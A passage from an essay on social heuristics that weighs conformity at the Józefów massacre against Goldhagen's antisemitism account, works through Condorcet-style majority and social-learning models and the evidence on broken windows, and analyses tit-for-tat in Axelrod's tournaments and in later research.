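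Some details of the day help a little. The ten or twelve moved only after one man had gone first, as they would if they were copying him. But they had just watched the major protect him, and may have been waiting to learn whether the offer was safe. Later that morning, at least one sergeant repeated the offer to his men, and nobody accepted. For small shootings in the following months, officers asked for volunteers or picked men who had not bothered to keep their distance. Some men volunteered repeatedly, so inaction can't fully explain the killing, at least after they had grown used to it.

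Haste probably mattered as well. Browning, quoted in LitCharts' study guide *Ordinary Men*, observed that the men had very little time to think when Trapp made his offer. White's experiments on presets are consistent with this, since defaults had more influence on hurried people. But haste explains the men's conduct in the morning better than in the afternoon, because the shooting lasted until dusk and many men who could have asked to stop went on.

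The outcome of such a scene may reveal little about the people in it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used examples like the following in 1978 to explain riots. Suppose each of 100 men has a threshold, the number of others he must see step out before he will do so himself. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The first man steps out, which moves the second, and eventually all 100 have left. If the second man's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first man would step out and nobody would follow. The two groups differ only by one point in one man's threshold, yet an observer would call one group humane and the other murderous. Nobody knows the thresholds at Józefów, but many more men might have stepped out if they had seen thirty do so instead of a dozen.

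The men who refused also depended less on their police careers, which had little to do with the group. One was a skilled craftsman with his own business, who told interrogators that he didn't mind if his police career went badly. The lieutenant owned a prosperous lumber firm and said much the same about promotion. He pointed out that the two captains were young career policemen who wanted to advance. So men who heard the same speech in the same half-circle faced different payoffs, which a description of the environment limited to the village square would leave out.

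### Goldhagen's alternative

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argues that the men killed because they shared a deep-rooted German antisemitism and thought the killing was right. He rejects the view that they were reluctant and killed under pressure from their comrades, and argues that few stepped out because few objected.

The men's horror seems to be evidence against him, but he argues that revulsion at blood and shattered bone need not be a moral objection, since soldiers new to combat also feel sick and lose their appetite. Navarick, a psychologist, reports this argument in *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm* (2012) and partly agrees. He thinks the men who stopped did so to escape their own distress, not to help the victims. He notes that the men who carried on were just as distressed, and that they tolerated killing better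 at the next massacre, about a month later. One policeman, who may have killed as many as 20 people before he quit, said it occurred to him only years later that it had not been right.

If men kill out of conformity rather than conviction, they should kill less when no one is watching, whereas convinced killers should carry on. Browning reports that some men did not shoot on patrol unless a "go-getter" who might report them was along, and that others disobeyed orders to shoot infants or people in hiding. This is the best evidence for conformity, but it comes from suspects, who had a strong motive to say they had spared people when nobody was there to contradict them. Navarick notes that Browning found many of these testimonies unusually candid. That makes the evidence more credible, but men who were candid about the shooting they did in company may not have been candid about what they did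 alone.

The two accounts also differ over how much the victims' identity should matter. Some of the evidence on this point favors the belief account. One man asked to be relieved after discovering that he had been about to shoot, or had just shot, a mother from the German city of Kassel who was with her daughter. The lieutenant who refused mentioned that he knew many Jews through his business. Both cases suggest that the men found it easier to kill people they had never counted as their own. A better test would be to compare how readily the same unit obeyed similar orders against civilians who were not Jewish.

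One difficulty for Goldhagen's emphasis on Germany is that many of the men who cleared the ghettos came from Ukraine, Lithuania and Latvia. The SS had recruited them from prisoner-of-war camps. They had not grown up in German political culture, yet they did much of the most brutal work. They may have been antisemitic themselves, and may have had strong reasons not to return to the camps.

The testimony can't settle the matter, because the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the policemen did not raise it. Browning wonders whether the silence is revealing, but draws no conclusion from it. He doesn't treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive. In *Ordinary Men* he writes that pervasive racism made it easier for the majority to conform, because it excluded the victims from the community to which the men felt obligations.

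That seems the most plausible reading. Copying can explain why doubtful members stay with a majority, but not what the majority is doing in the first place. To explain Józefów, one needs the regime, the order and a decade of propaganda as well as the rule "don't break ranks".

### When a majority carries information

People also copy for a quite different purpose, which is to find out what to do. Take a new nurse who sees a colleague make a mistake with a patient's medicine and doesn't know whether it is serious enough to report. She asks nine other nurses what they did in similar cases, and does what most of them did. Suppose that each of the nine judged correctly with probability p, and that their errors are independent, so that one nurse's mistake makes no other nurse's mistake more likely. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

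P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 9

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k nurses out of nine. With p = 0.6 the sum is 0.73, so a new nurse who copies the majority of nine colleagues, each right 60 percent of the time, will be right 73 percent of the time. With 101 colleagues she would be right about 98 percent of the time.

When p = 0.4, the pattern reverses. The majority in a group of nine is right 27 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in a 1785 work on voting that majorities amplify whatever tendency their members have. A large majority is therefore strong evidence if each member is more likely than not to be right, and misleading otherwise. A hospital that punishes staff for reporting errors could easily push p below one half, and a newcomer can't tell from the size of the majority which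 kind of hospital she is in.

The gain also depends on how independent the nurses' errors are. Suppose the nine nurses work in three teams of three, and in each team two follow the senior nurse. The nine opinions then contain only three judgments, and with p = 0.6 the majority is right 65 percent of the time. If all nine follow the same person, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, no better than asking that person. The more the nurses copy one another, the less the new nurse can learn by copying them, even though their agreement makes the majority look more convincing.

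The men at Józefów could observe very little of what their comrades thought. If many of them privately thought the order was wrong, a secret ballot might have shown it, though Navarick's evidence gives some reason to doubt that many had reached a judgment. Each man saw several hundred others standing still, and they could have been willing, appalled, confused or waiting for somebody else to move. Their apparent unanimity was excellent evidence of how to keep one's place in the battalion but almost no evidence of what was right.

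Gigerenzer stresses acceptance more than information as a benefit of copying the majority. He writes that imitating the majority "virtually guarantees social acceptance", and that those who refuse to imitate their culture risk being called cowards or oddballs. His example among American teenagers is the virginity pledge, a public promise not to have sex before marriage. According to a 2009 study he cites, teenagers who had made the pledge were just as likely to have premarital sex as similar teenagers who had not, and less likely to use contraception when they did. He suggests that they copied their friends both in making the pledge and in later having sex. Because they thought they controlled their own behavior, they had not prepared for breaking the promise.

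The study shows that a public promise can be a poor predictor of conduct. Peer copying could explain this, but so could desire or the passage of several years. Support for copying in particular would require evidence that teenagers kept their pledges only if their close friends did. Even then, the pattern could arise because teenagers choose friends who are like them.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sunstein counted "do what the majority does" among the rules that can lead to moral error. No defensible standard makes the majority right at Józefów, so the usual reply, that an error needs a stated standard, fails there. The calculation makes Sunstein's warning more useful by showing what to check before following a crowd, namely whether its members have some reason to favor the wrong choice and how many of them made up their own minds.

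### When the right act changes

A rule that worked for years can fail after a change that most people have not noticed. Customs about smoking around children, or about hitting them, had to change after people learned of the damage. Suppose everyone in a community of 100 people does the right thing, and then the right thing changes. Twenty people discover this for themselves, and the other 80 copy the majority of the community. Those 80 will still be wrong next year, because 80 percent of the people they look at are wrong.

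Now suppose each of the 80 copies one person picked at random. In the first round, a fifth of them happen to pick a discoverer, so 20 + 16 = 36 people are right. In the next round, each copier has a 36 percent chance of picking someone who is right, which brings the total to about 49. The round after that brings it to about 59. The share who are right after n rounds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 100 percent. The random copiers do better than the majority copiers only because they don't discard the minority's opinion.

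Real people seldom know what the whole community does. They see a few neighbors. If each copier looks at three random people and does what at least two of them do, the result lies somewhere in between, at least to begin with:

| Rounds of copying | Copy one random person | Copy the majority of three | Copy the majority of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 20% |
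| 2 | 49% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 43% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 52% | 20% |
| 7 | 83% | 87% | 20% |

Copying the majority of three spreads a new behavior more slowly than random copying at first, because it favors whatever is already common. Once more than half the community has adopted the behavior, the same bias speeds its spread, and by the seventh round majority copying has overtaken random copying. A conformist community therefore resists a moral change, whether for better or worse, while it is rare and completes it quickly once it is popular. That resistance is an argument for conformity in a community that already behaves well.

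Whether the community recovers depends on the number of discoverers. With 20 in 100, it always does. With 10 in 100, random copying still leads to recovery eventually, but copying the majority of three raises the share who are right from 10 to about 17 percent and no further. When fewer than one in nine are discoverers, too few people are right to outweigh the old habit in samples of three, and a community that copies the majority stays stuck until something else changes.

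Evolutionary theorists study the same problem under the name of social learning. They use models to work out whether natural selection would favor copying, so they measure success by survival and reproduction, not moral worth. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published one such model in 1988. Suppose, in round numbers, that doing the right thing is worth 10, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and the effort of finding out which is which takes away 3. People who learn for themselves then end up with 7. Copiers avoid that loss. While they are rare they do very well, because almost everyone they copy has just worked out the answer. As they multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. They stop spreading when they are right only 70 percent of the time, because they then average 7 too. At that point everyone averages 7, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

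So a habit of copying can spread because it benefits each copier, yet leave the group no better off. This result assumes that people copy blindly. Suppose instead that a copier could tell whether what she had copied worked, and worked out the answer herself when it didn't. With a 70 percent chance of copying something right, she would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1. This requires accurate feedback, which is easier to get about hunting techniques than about morals.

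Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd (1998) modeled conformist bias, a tendency to adopt the common behavior more often than its frequency in the group. The majority-of-three rule has this bias, since someone who uses it in a group where 60 percent do something will do it 65 percent of the time. Henrich and Boyd found that selection favors the bias under a broad range of conditions, largely the same ones that favor learning from others at all. This is a reason to expect people to be conformists. It may also explain why neighboring groups stay different, because a newcomer who copies the local majority gives up his old customs.

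Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson (2009) studied environments that vary more realistically, and the title of their paper states their conclusion: *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse in realistically variable environments*. In many natural environments, conditions drift slowly for a long time and then change a great deal. While conditions are calm, people who put effort into learning for themselves do slightly worse than conformists and become rarer. When the big change comes, there may be too few of them left to lead the others to behavior that suits the new conditions. In terms of the calculation above, their share of the community has fallen below one in nine.

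The models describe populations over many generations and shouldn't be read as forecasts about a particular society, but the mechanism can work without genes. If nothing has gone wrong in an office for twenty years, probably few people there still check things for themselves, and the staff have good reason to trust one another's habits until those habits fail. This gives "mismatch" a more definite meaning than it has in most of Gigerenzer's examples. Majority copying fits an environment that changes slowly compared with the rate at which people discover things independently, and copying tends to reduce that rate.

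### Repairing visible disorder

If people do what they think their peers do, visible misconduct will lead to more misconduct, and a city can interrupt the process by removing the signs of it. Gigerenzer therefore recommends the program known as "fixing broken windows", in which a city repairs windows and streetlights and cleans sidewalks and subway stations. He says that the program, together with zero tolerance of minor offences, substantially reduced petty crime in New York and may have reduced major crime as well.

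New York is weak evidence for this. The city changed its policing and its streets at the same time, so even if the program caused the entire fall in crime, we couldn't tell which part worked. Arresting a vandal stops him from breaking windows, whether or not anyone was copying him. Crime also fell during the 1990s in many American cities without the program.

Field experiments test the mechanism more directly. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg (2008) altered places in the Dutch city of Groningen and watched what passers-by did. In one experiment, they hung flyers on the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley. More cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground when the wall was covered in graffiti than when it was clean. In another, they left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox, with a banknote visible through its window. More people stole it when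 the mailbox had graffiti on it or litter around it.

These results are striking because the researchers created the disorder themselves, so it can't just be a sign that the area was poor or badly policed. But they fit majority copying only loosely. A person who steals an envelope beside a pile of litter isn't copying the litterer. Keizer and his colleagues think that seeing others break one norm weakens people's concern to act properly in general, which is a broader effect than copying peers. A few tags on a wall also don't show what the majority does, because one person may have painted them all. Dropping a flyer is much less serious than assault, so the results may not extend to violent crime.

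Daniel O'Brien, Chelsea Farrell and Brandon Welsh (2019) examined the longer-term claim in *Looking Through Broken Windows*, a meta-analysis of neighborhood studies. They found no consistent evidence that living amid disorder makes residents more aggressive or makes them think worse of their neighborhood, and they attributed the apparent effects to weak research designs. A typical weakness is failing to account for poverty, which can cause both the disorder and the aggression. Another is asking the same residents how messy the street is and how afraid they feel, because an anxious person may give gloomy answers to both.

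The two findings can both be true. A dirty alley might make someone careless for the next minute without making him a more aggressive person. The meta-analysis undermines the inference from a momentary effect to a lasting one, and the case for preventing serious crime by cleaning up depends heavily on that inference.

Cleaning up may still work for other reasons. Charles Branas and colleagues (2018) had randomly chosen vacant lots in Philadelphia cleaned and planted, and gun violence fell around the treated lots in the poorest neighborhoods. Copying might have contributed, but a mown lot is also a bad place to hide a gun, and it brings neighbors outdoors, where they can see what is going on. Anthony Braga, Cory Schnell and Brandon Welsh (2024) reviewed police programs against disorder and found that they reduced crime on average. The benefit came mainly from programs in which officers worked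 on specific local problems, often with residents, while aggressive enforcement against minor offenses had no clear effect. If so, the "zero tolerance" half of the policy Gigerenzer praises has less support than the other half.

To find out whether copying is the cause, researchers would have to change what people believe about their peers without changing the street itself. For example, they could truthfully tell one group of residents how few of their neighbors dump rubbish, tell another group nothing, and compare what the two groups then do. The same reasoning is a case against the common public campaigns in which a city announces that thousands of people are dodging fares or dumping rubbish, because anyone who follows the majority will take the announcement as permission.

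## In which conditions does tit-for-tat keep cooperation going?

A person who plays tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats whatever their partner did last. This requires only one partner, rather than the crowd needed to copy the majority, but the two must be likely to meet again.

Researchers have studied it mostly in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual points for one round:

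| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Defecting earns two extra points if the partner cooperates and one extra point if the partner defects. In a single round, two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. Theorists usually add that 2R must exceed T + S, so that partners can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

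In the repeated version the same two players go on meeting, so a defection now can cost something later.

### How likely must another round be?

Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another one. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points in every round, so each can expect a total of

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

Could one of them do better by cheating? Since tit-for-tat depends only on the last move, there are just two plans to check besides steady cooperation. One is to defect every time, which earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. This doesn't pay as long as

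R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2

The other is to defect, make peace by cooperating while the partner retaliates, and then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and it doesn't pay as long as

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²), or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if neither plan earns more than cooperating, so w must be at least 2/3, the larger of the two values. At w = 2/3, the game lasts three rounds on average. The alternating cheater gains 2 points in one round and gives up 3 in the next to restore cooperation, which lowers its expected score if the next round is likely enough to happen.

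This shows that tit-for-tat can last once people use it, but it is harder to establish. Among people who always defect, a lone tit-for-tat player earns one point less with each new partner than a defector would, and never makes it up. When w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players can expect 30 points each, two defectors 10 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector 9. If a share p of a tit-for-tat player's partners use the same rule, and defectors mostly meet one another, tit-for-tat does better than defection when 30p + 9(1 − p) > 10. This requires p to be above 1/21, or about 5 percent, so a small group can establish tit-for-tat if its members deal with one another even occasionally.

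It also matters that nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player gains by defecting. If both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament to learn how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma well against opponents whose rules are unknown. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the results. He recruited 14 entrants, mainly experts in game theory, who each submitted a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points per match. Mutual cooperation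 throughout a match would have earned each player 600 points, and mutual defection 200.

Axelrod (1980) described the next tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It drew 62 entries from people who could study the earlier results. This time entrants didn't know how long a match would last. They knew only that each move had about a third of one percent chance of being the last, so w was 0.997, far above the threshold. Tit-for-tat won again. In *The evolution of cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) attributed its success to four traits: it was nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

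Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It won Axelrod's first tournament by getting decent scores with many partners, and its win depended on who they were. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-examined the tournament scores. The eight nice programs took the top eight places and did about equally well against one another, so their order depended largely on two other programs, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Against one of these, tit-for-tat scored 597 points, while six of the other seven nice programs scored 309 or less.

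Rapoport and colleagues also tried a different format, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of the time, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 percent. (Axelrod still counted a program as nice if it defected only at the very end.) In their matches with tit-for-tat, these two programs scored 600 points to its 595, as happens when one side cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. This suggests that they gained their edge over tit-for-tat from knowing when the match would end. The re-analysis shows that the format matters, but it is weaker evidence about relationships whose end nobody can foresee.

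Luck also helped tit-for-tat win Axelrod's second tournament. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Borufsen's entry might have become the famous rule with different random numbers.

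Programs in this field also cooperated unusually often, 75 percent of the time on average, probably because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before and designed their programs to cooperate with it. Borufsen's program was a more elaborate tit-for-tat that could break out of a run of retaliation and stopped cooperating with partners that seemed hostile or random. These precautions brought little benefit in the original field. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of all moves at random, however, average cooperation fell to 65 percent and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They call this test slightly unfair, since the entrants would have prepared for errors if they had known about them.

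### What one mistake does

Suppose Anna and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Anna defects by accident. In the next round, Ben retaliates while Anna copies his earlier cooperation. The round after, Anna retaliates and Ben cooperates. They keep taking turns punishing each other, averaging 2.5 points each a round, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting.

To find the long-run average, follow a single move as it passes back and forth. Anna's move in round 1 determines Ben's in round 2, which determines Anna's in round 3, and so on. A separate chain begins with Ben's move in round 1. At each step there is a small chance of an error that turns cooperation into defection, and the same chance of one that turns defection into cooperation. In the long run, each chain therefore consists of defections half of the time. The two chains are independent, so all four combinations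 of moves become equally common:

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes eventually do no better than two people tossing coins. The error rate affects only how long this decline takes. If each player errs in 1 percent of moves, each has a 68 percent chance of cooperating in round 50 and a 52 percent chance in round 150. Tit-for-tat therefore works well in a relationship that is long enough to make cheating unprofitable but short enough that mistakes are unlikely.

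In Axelrod's first tournament, a program called Joss played tit-for-tat but occasionally defected without provocation. Joss scored 230 points against tit-for-tat, which scored 225, barely more than each would have scored if both had defected throughout. Both averaged much less than 2.25 points per round because Joss never cooperated by accident, so nothing could end the mutual defection once it had begun.

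### How much forgiveness is safe?

The obvious fix is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat, which goes back to *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992), always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability g. This probability has to be high enough to keep feuds short but low enough that players don't gain by defecting.

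In a long relationship, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R = 2 points. With probability 1 − g the partner retaliates, which costs the player R − S = 3 points. The cheat doesn't profit as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

Someone who always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) points, which exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2. So forgiveness is safe against both kinds of cheating only up to g = 1/3. Two players who forgive this often average 2.97 points when 1 percent of moves are errors.

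The safe amount of forgiveness shrinks as another round becomes less likely. If the next round happens with probability w, the share of defections forgiven, g, can be at most 1 − 2/(3w). This limit is about a quarter at w = 0.9 and zero at w = 2/3, the threshold for plain tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-two-tats deals with mistakes by retaliating only after two defections in a row. A single accidental defection therefore triggers no retaliation, but a partner who notices the rule can defect every other round and average 4 points.

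Under win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1993, players repeat their own last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switch if it earned 0 or 1, instead of copying their partner. If Anna defects by mistake against Ben, she gets 5 and keeps defecting, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. The rule does badly against a constant defector because the player returns to cooperation every second round and gets exploited.

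| Rule | Average with a copy of itself, 1% errors | Average against a constant defector | What the defector averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

These are long-run averages, and the last two columns leave out errors. The bottom right figure is a problem for win-stay, lose-shift because a constant defector averages exactly what a cooperator would get and also collects the 5 points first. With these payoffs, defecting against this rule earns at least slightly more than cooperating for any w below 1. So the rule that recovers best from mistakes with a well-meaning partner is not the best one where defectors are common.

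### Which traits win where?

Testing whether any rule does well in general requires varying the opponents, the length of the matches and the error rate together. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 strategies. They used four settings: matches of fixed length, matches with errors, matches that could end after any round, and matches with both errors and uncertain endings. Their main results cover error rates and ending probabilities of up to 10 percent.

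No strategy did well in every setting. In error-free matches of fixed length, ten of the top 15 strategies were programs that the three researchers and several colleagues had trained against a large set of opponents in earlier work. In matches with errors, the best was DBS, a program designed to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. Tit-for-tat did not make the top 15 in any setting. In an earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) reported that tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the field in its best setting.

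From the winners, Glynatsi and colleagues drew the following advice:

- Be nice when there are no errors or when matches are long.
- Retaliate readily in short matches, and be more generous when there are errors.
- Be a little envious, which in practice means exploiting weak opponents to some extent.
- Don't be afraid to be clever.
- Adapt to the field, and cooperate about as often as the average player does.

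The last item may explain tit-for-tat's early success, since a player who copies every partner cooperates about as often as its partners do. The evidence for the advice on generosity is weaker. Winners often forgave around half of the defections they suffered, but across all strategies, forgiving more was associated with a worse rank in every setting, though the penalty was much smaller in the regression for matches with errors. Forgiving too readily also seems to limit tit-for-two-tats' success. It ranked third among noisy tournaments in the earlier version, but only because that ranking included error rates above one half, where a program mostly does the opposite of what its rule prescribes.

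Tit-for-tat does very well when most partners reciprocate, mistakes are rare and the relationship is likely to continue, but it is not the best rule in general. It is also hard to displace in such a setting. When Knight and colleagues added every combination of one to four newer strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how many they added. But when they added 209 at once, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

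A tournament rank is also an imperfect measure of how well a program keeps cooperation going. A program can rank higher by exploiting weak opponents, which destroys cooperation with them. Someone who wants to keep a working relationship going may reasonably prefer a rule that ranks lower.

### What do people play?

The tournaments tested programs, so they can't show what people do. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments in which Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat to Axelrod, and Albert Chammah had people play seven versions of the game with different payoffs. The rate of cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 percent and was lowest in a version with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. By the earlier formula, tit-for-tat would need a w of at least 49/51 there, which means an average of about 25 rounds instead of three. One would expect people to cooperate less in that version if they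 responded to the temptation to defect and the risk of being exploited, whatever rule they used.

A cooperation rate alone can't identify the rule. As long as both players cooperate, tit-for-tat looks the same as all its variants, and the same as a "grudger" who cooperates until the first defection and never again. They come apart only when something goes wrong. Suppose a partner cooperates (C) in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and defects (D) in rounds 2 and 4:

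| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grudger | C | C | D | D | D |

Telling the four rules apart takes all five rounds, and a real player may also change rules or make mistakes. Two later studies examine which rules people use: *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, 2019) and *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, 2012). The phrase "slow to anger" would describe tit-for-two-tats better than tit-for-tat, which retaliates at once.

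### From the game to moral life

Gigerenzer counts experimental games among the "small worlds", and most of the evidence for tit-for-tat comes from such a game. The players know the payoffs, have two options and see exactly what their partner did. Axelrod's entrants faced one real uncertainty, because they didn't know which rules the others would use. But they never had to decide whether a colleague who didn't answer an email was defecting, ill or busy. They also couldn't apologise, leave for another partner or ask a friend to mediate.

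We can't apply the exact numbers to real relationships. Nobody knows the payoffs of a friendship, for example, so nobody can say whether it is above w = 2/3. The direction of the effects is more likely to hold in them. Cooperation based on returning favors should weaken when people expect to move away, when betrayal becomes more profitable or when they often misread each other. People can test these predictions by looking for cases where they fail, which makes tit-for-tat better specified than most of the rules on Gigerenzer's list.

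Another objection is that a model of this kind describes behavior but not motives. Veit (2019), in *Modeling Morality*, discusses the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander's distinction between conforming to morality "thinly" and "thickly". Someone who shares fairly only to protect their reputation conforms thinly. To conform thickly, a person also needs enough of the beliefs, intentions and desires that we associate with acting morally. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly cautions that explaining how fair behavior could evolve doesn't explain the concepts we use to judge it. Veit grants this gap but thinks critics underrate the models, which show that moral behavior could have arisen without anything mysterious. Gigerenzer's claim is about behavior, so the missing motives do little to weaken it.

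More seriously, "cooperation" in the game means only that two players benefit each other. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately, and the suspects cooperate by keeping quiet about their crime. Companies that fix prices can use tit-for-tat against a member who undercuts the others, and the better it works, the more their customers pay. The threshold for w is the same for them as for good neighbors. The game also leaves out people who can neither return a favor nor retaliate, such as a stranger one will never see again or a patient with advanced dementia. Many people treat them well anyway, perhaps partly from habits formed with partners they do meet again, but tit-for-tat can't explain this behavior by what the other person will do next.

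## How does a person come to use one rule rather than another?

Suppose Maria discovers that a colleague is padding his expenses. If she says nothing, she may be sticking with the default, or copying coworkers who also say nothing. If she reports him, she may be doing what a compliance officer asked, or retaliating because he once reported her. Since some rule fits either choice, the theory can't predict what she will do, or be contradicted by it, unless it also specifies which rule she will use.

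At Józefów, the theory clearly predicted that a man would stay in line, because several rules led to that same action. Maria's case is harder because the rules lead to opposite actions. Gigerenzer thinks that people tend to select heuristics, consciously or unconsciously, to suit the task, and he describes two ways the environment affects which one they select.

### Which rules does a situation allow?

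The environment can rule some heuristics out. People can't stick with a default if no option is preset, or copy peers whose behavior they can't see. When several rules remain possible, other features of the situation make one more likely. In research on decision making, these include the time available, the payoffs and how much different pieces of information overlap.

For social rules, Gigerenzer turns to the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who in 1992 distinguished four kinds of relationship that people move between in the course of a day. Gigerenzer proposes that they trigger different rules:

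| Relationship | How people treat one another | Rule it tends to trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Equality matching | They keep favors in balance, as in a babysitting co-op | Divide equally |
| Market pricing | They weigh costs and benefits, as in business | Divide by contribution |
| Authority ranking | Subordinates defer, and superiors look after them | Follow an authority's requests |
| Community sharing | They treat group members as equivalent, as when sharing a commons | None named |

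Say three people earn 900 euros by painting a house, and they have worked 10, 20 and 60 hours. Dividing the money equally gives each of them 300 euros, while dividing it by contribution gives them 100, 200 and 600. Friends would probably divide it equally, and contractors by contribution.

But the painters might be three brothers who run a firm together. If we decide that they were acting as brothers only after seeing them split the money equally, the four relationships explain no more than the rules did. Gigerenzer accepts that one situation can trigger conflicting rules, but he doesn't say how to predict which one a person will follow. In Jerry Burger's version of the Milgram experiment, for example, a peer refused to continue but the experimenter told the participant to go on.

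Felin and Koenderink (2022) raise a more general problem in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*. Research on heuristics usually starts with a given list of cues, but real surroundings contain indefinitely many, and people notice different ones depending on what they are looking for. A researcher could make the prediction testable by asking the brothers beforehand whether they see the job as a family matter or a business one. The trigger would then partly be the brothers' own view of the situation, so an outside description of the environment would not be enough to predict which rule they use.

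A situation that looks familiar may also trigger a rule that doesn't have its usual effect there. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, gave 308 people ten cents each and let them transfer any part of it to a partner who faced the same choice. The researchers multiplied each transfer by a number between 2 and 10. About 19 percent of participants gave exactly half, and that percentage didn't detectably change with the multiplier. When the multiplier is 10, someone who gives half keeps five cents and the partner receives fifty, so the split produces equal payoffs only if the partner also gives half.

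When Capraro and colleagues asked people why they gave half, only 24 percent of the answers mentioned fairness as the main reason, even though giving half looks like an equality rule carried over from ordinary sharing. Other people expected their partner to give half, were unsure what the partner would do, or wanted a compromise between generosity and self-interest.

### Learning from what pays

If people choose a rule by weighing the costs and benefits of each, they still have to do the calculation that heuristics were supposed to replace. Rieskamp (2008) points out in *The importance of learning when making inferences* that this also threatens an infinite regress, because people would need a strategy for weighing their strategies, and a way to select that one as well.

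Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which rules to use from what happens when they use them. (The letters stand for "strategy selection learning".) In their model, a person has an expectancy q for each rule, which is a running score of how well it has paid. The chance of using rule A is its share of the total:

chance of using A = q(A) / [q(A) + q(B) + …]

After each use, the person adds the payoff to the score of the rule they used. The other scores stay the same.

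If rules A and B both start with a score of 10, each has a 50 percent chance of being used. After the person uses A four times and earns 5 each time, A's score is 30 and B's is still 10. A's chance of being used is now 30/40, or 75 percent.

Then the environment changes, so that A earns nothing and B would earn 5. A keeps its 75 percent share until the person tries B, which takes four rounds on average. That success raises B's share to a third, so the next success takes three more rounds on average, and the two after that take 2.5 and 2.2. B therefore needs about 12 rounds to catch up with the lead that A built in four rounds. If A had succeeded 20 times before the change, B would need about 78 rounds.

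B catches up much faster if A starts to do damage. If each use of A now lowers its score by 5 points, the gap between the scores shrinks by 5 in every round, whichever rule the person uses. It then takes B 4 rounds to catch up instead of 12, or 20 instead of 78.

This difference matters especially in morals, because the person who follows a rule is often not the one it harms. A manager who always promotes whoever his colleagues favor may treat some people very unfairly without suffering for it. In the model, guilt or criticism would count against the rule, but only after he finds out about the harm.

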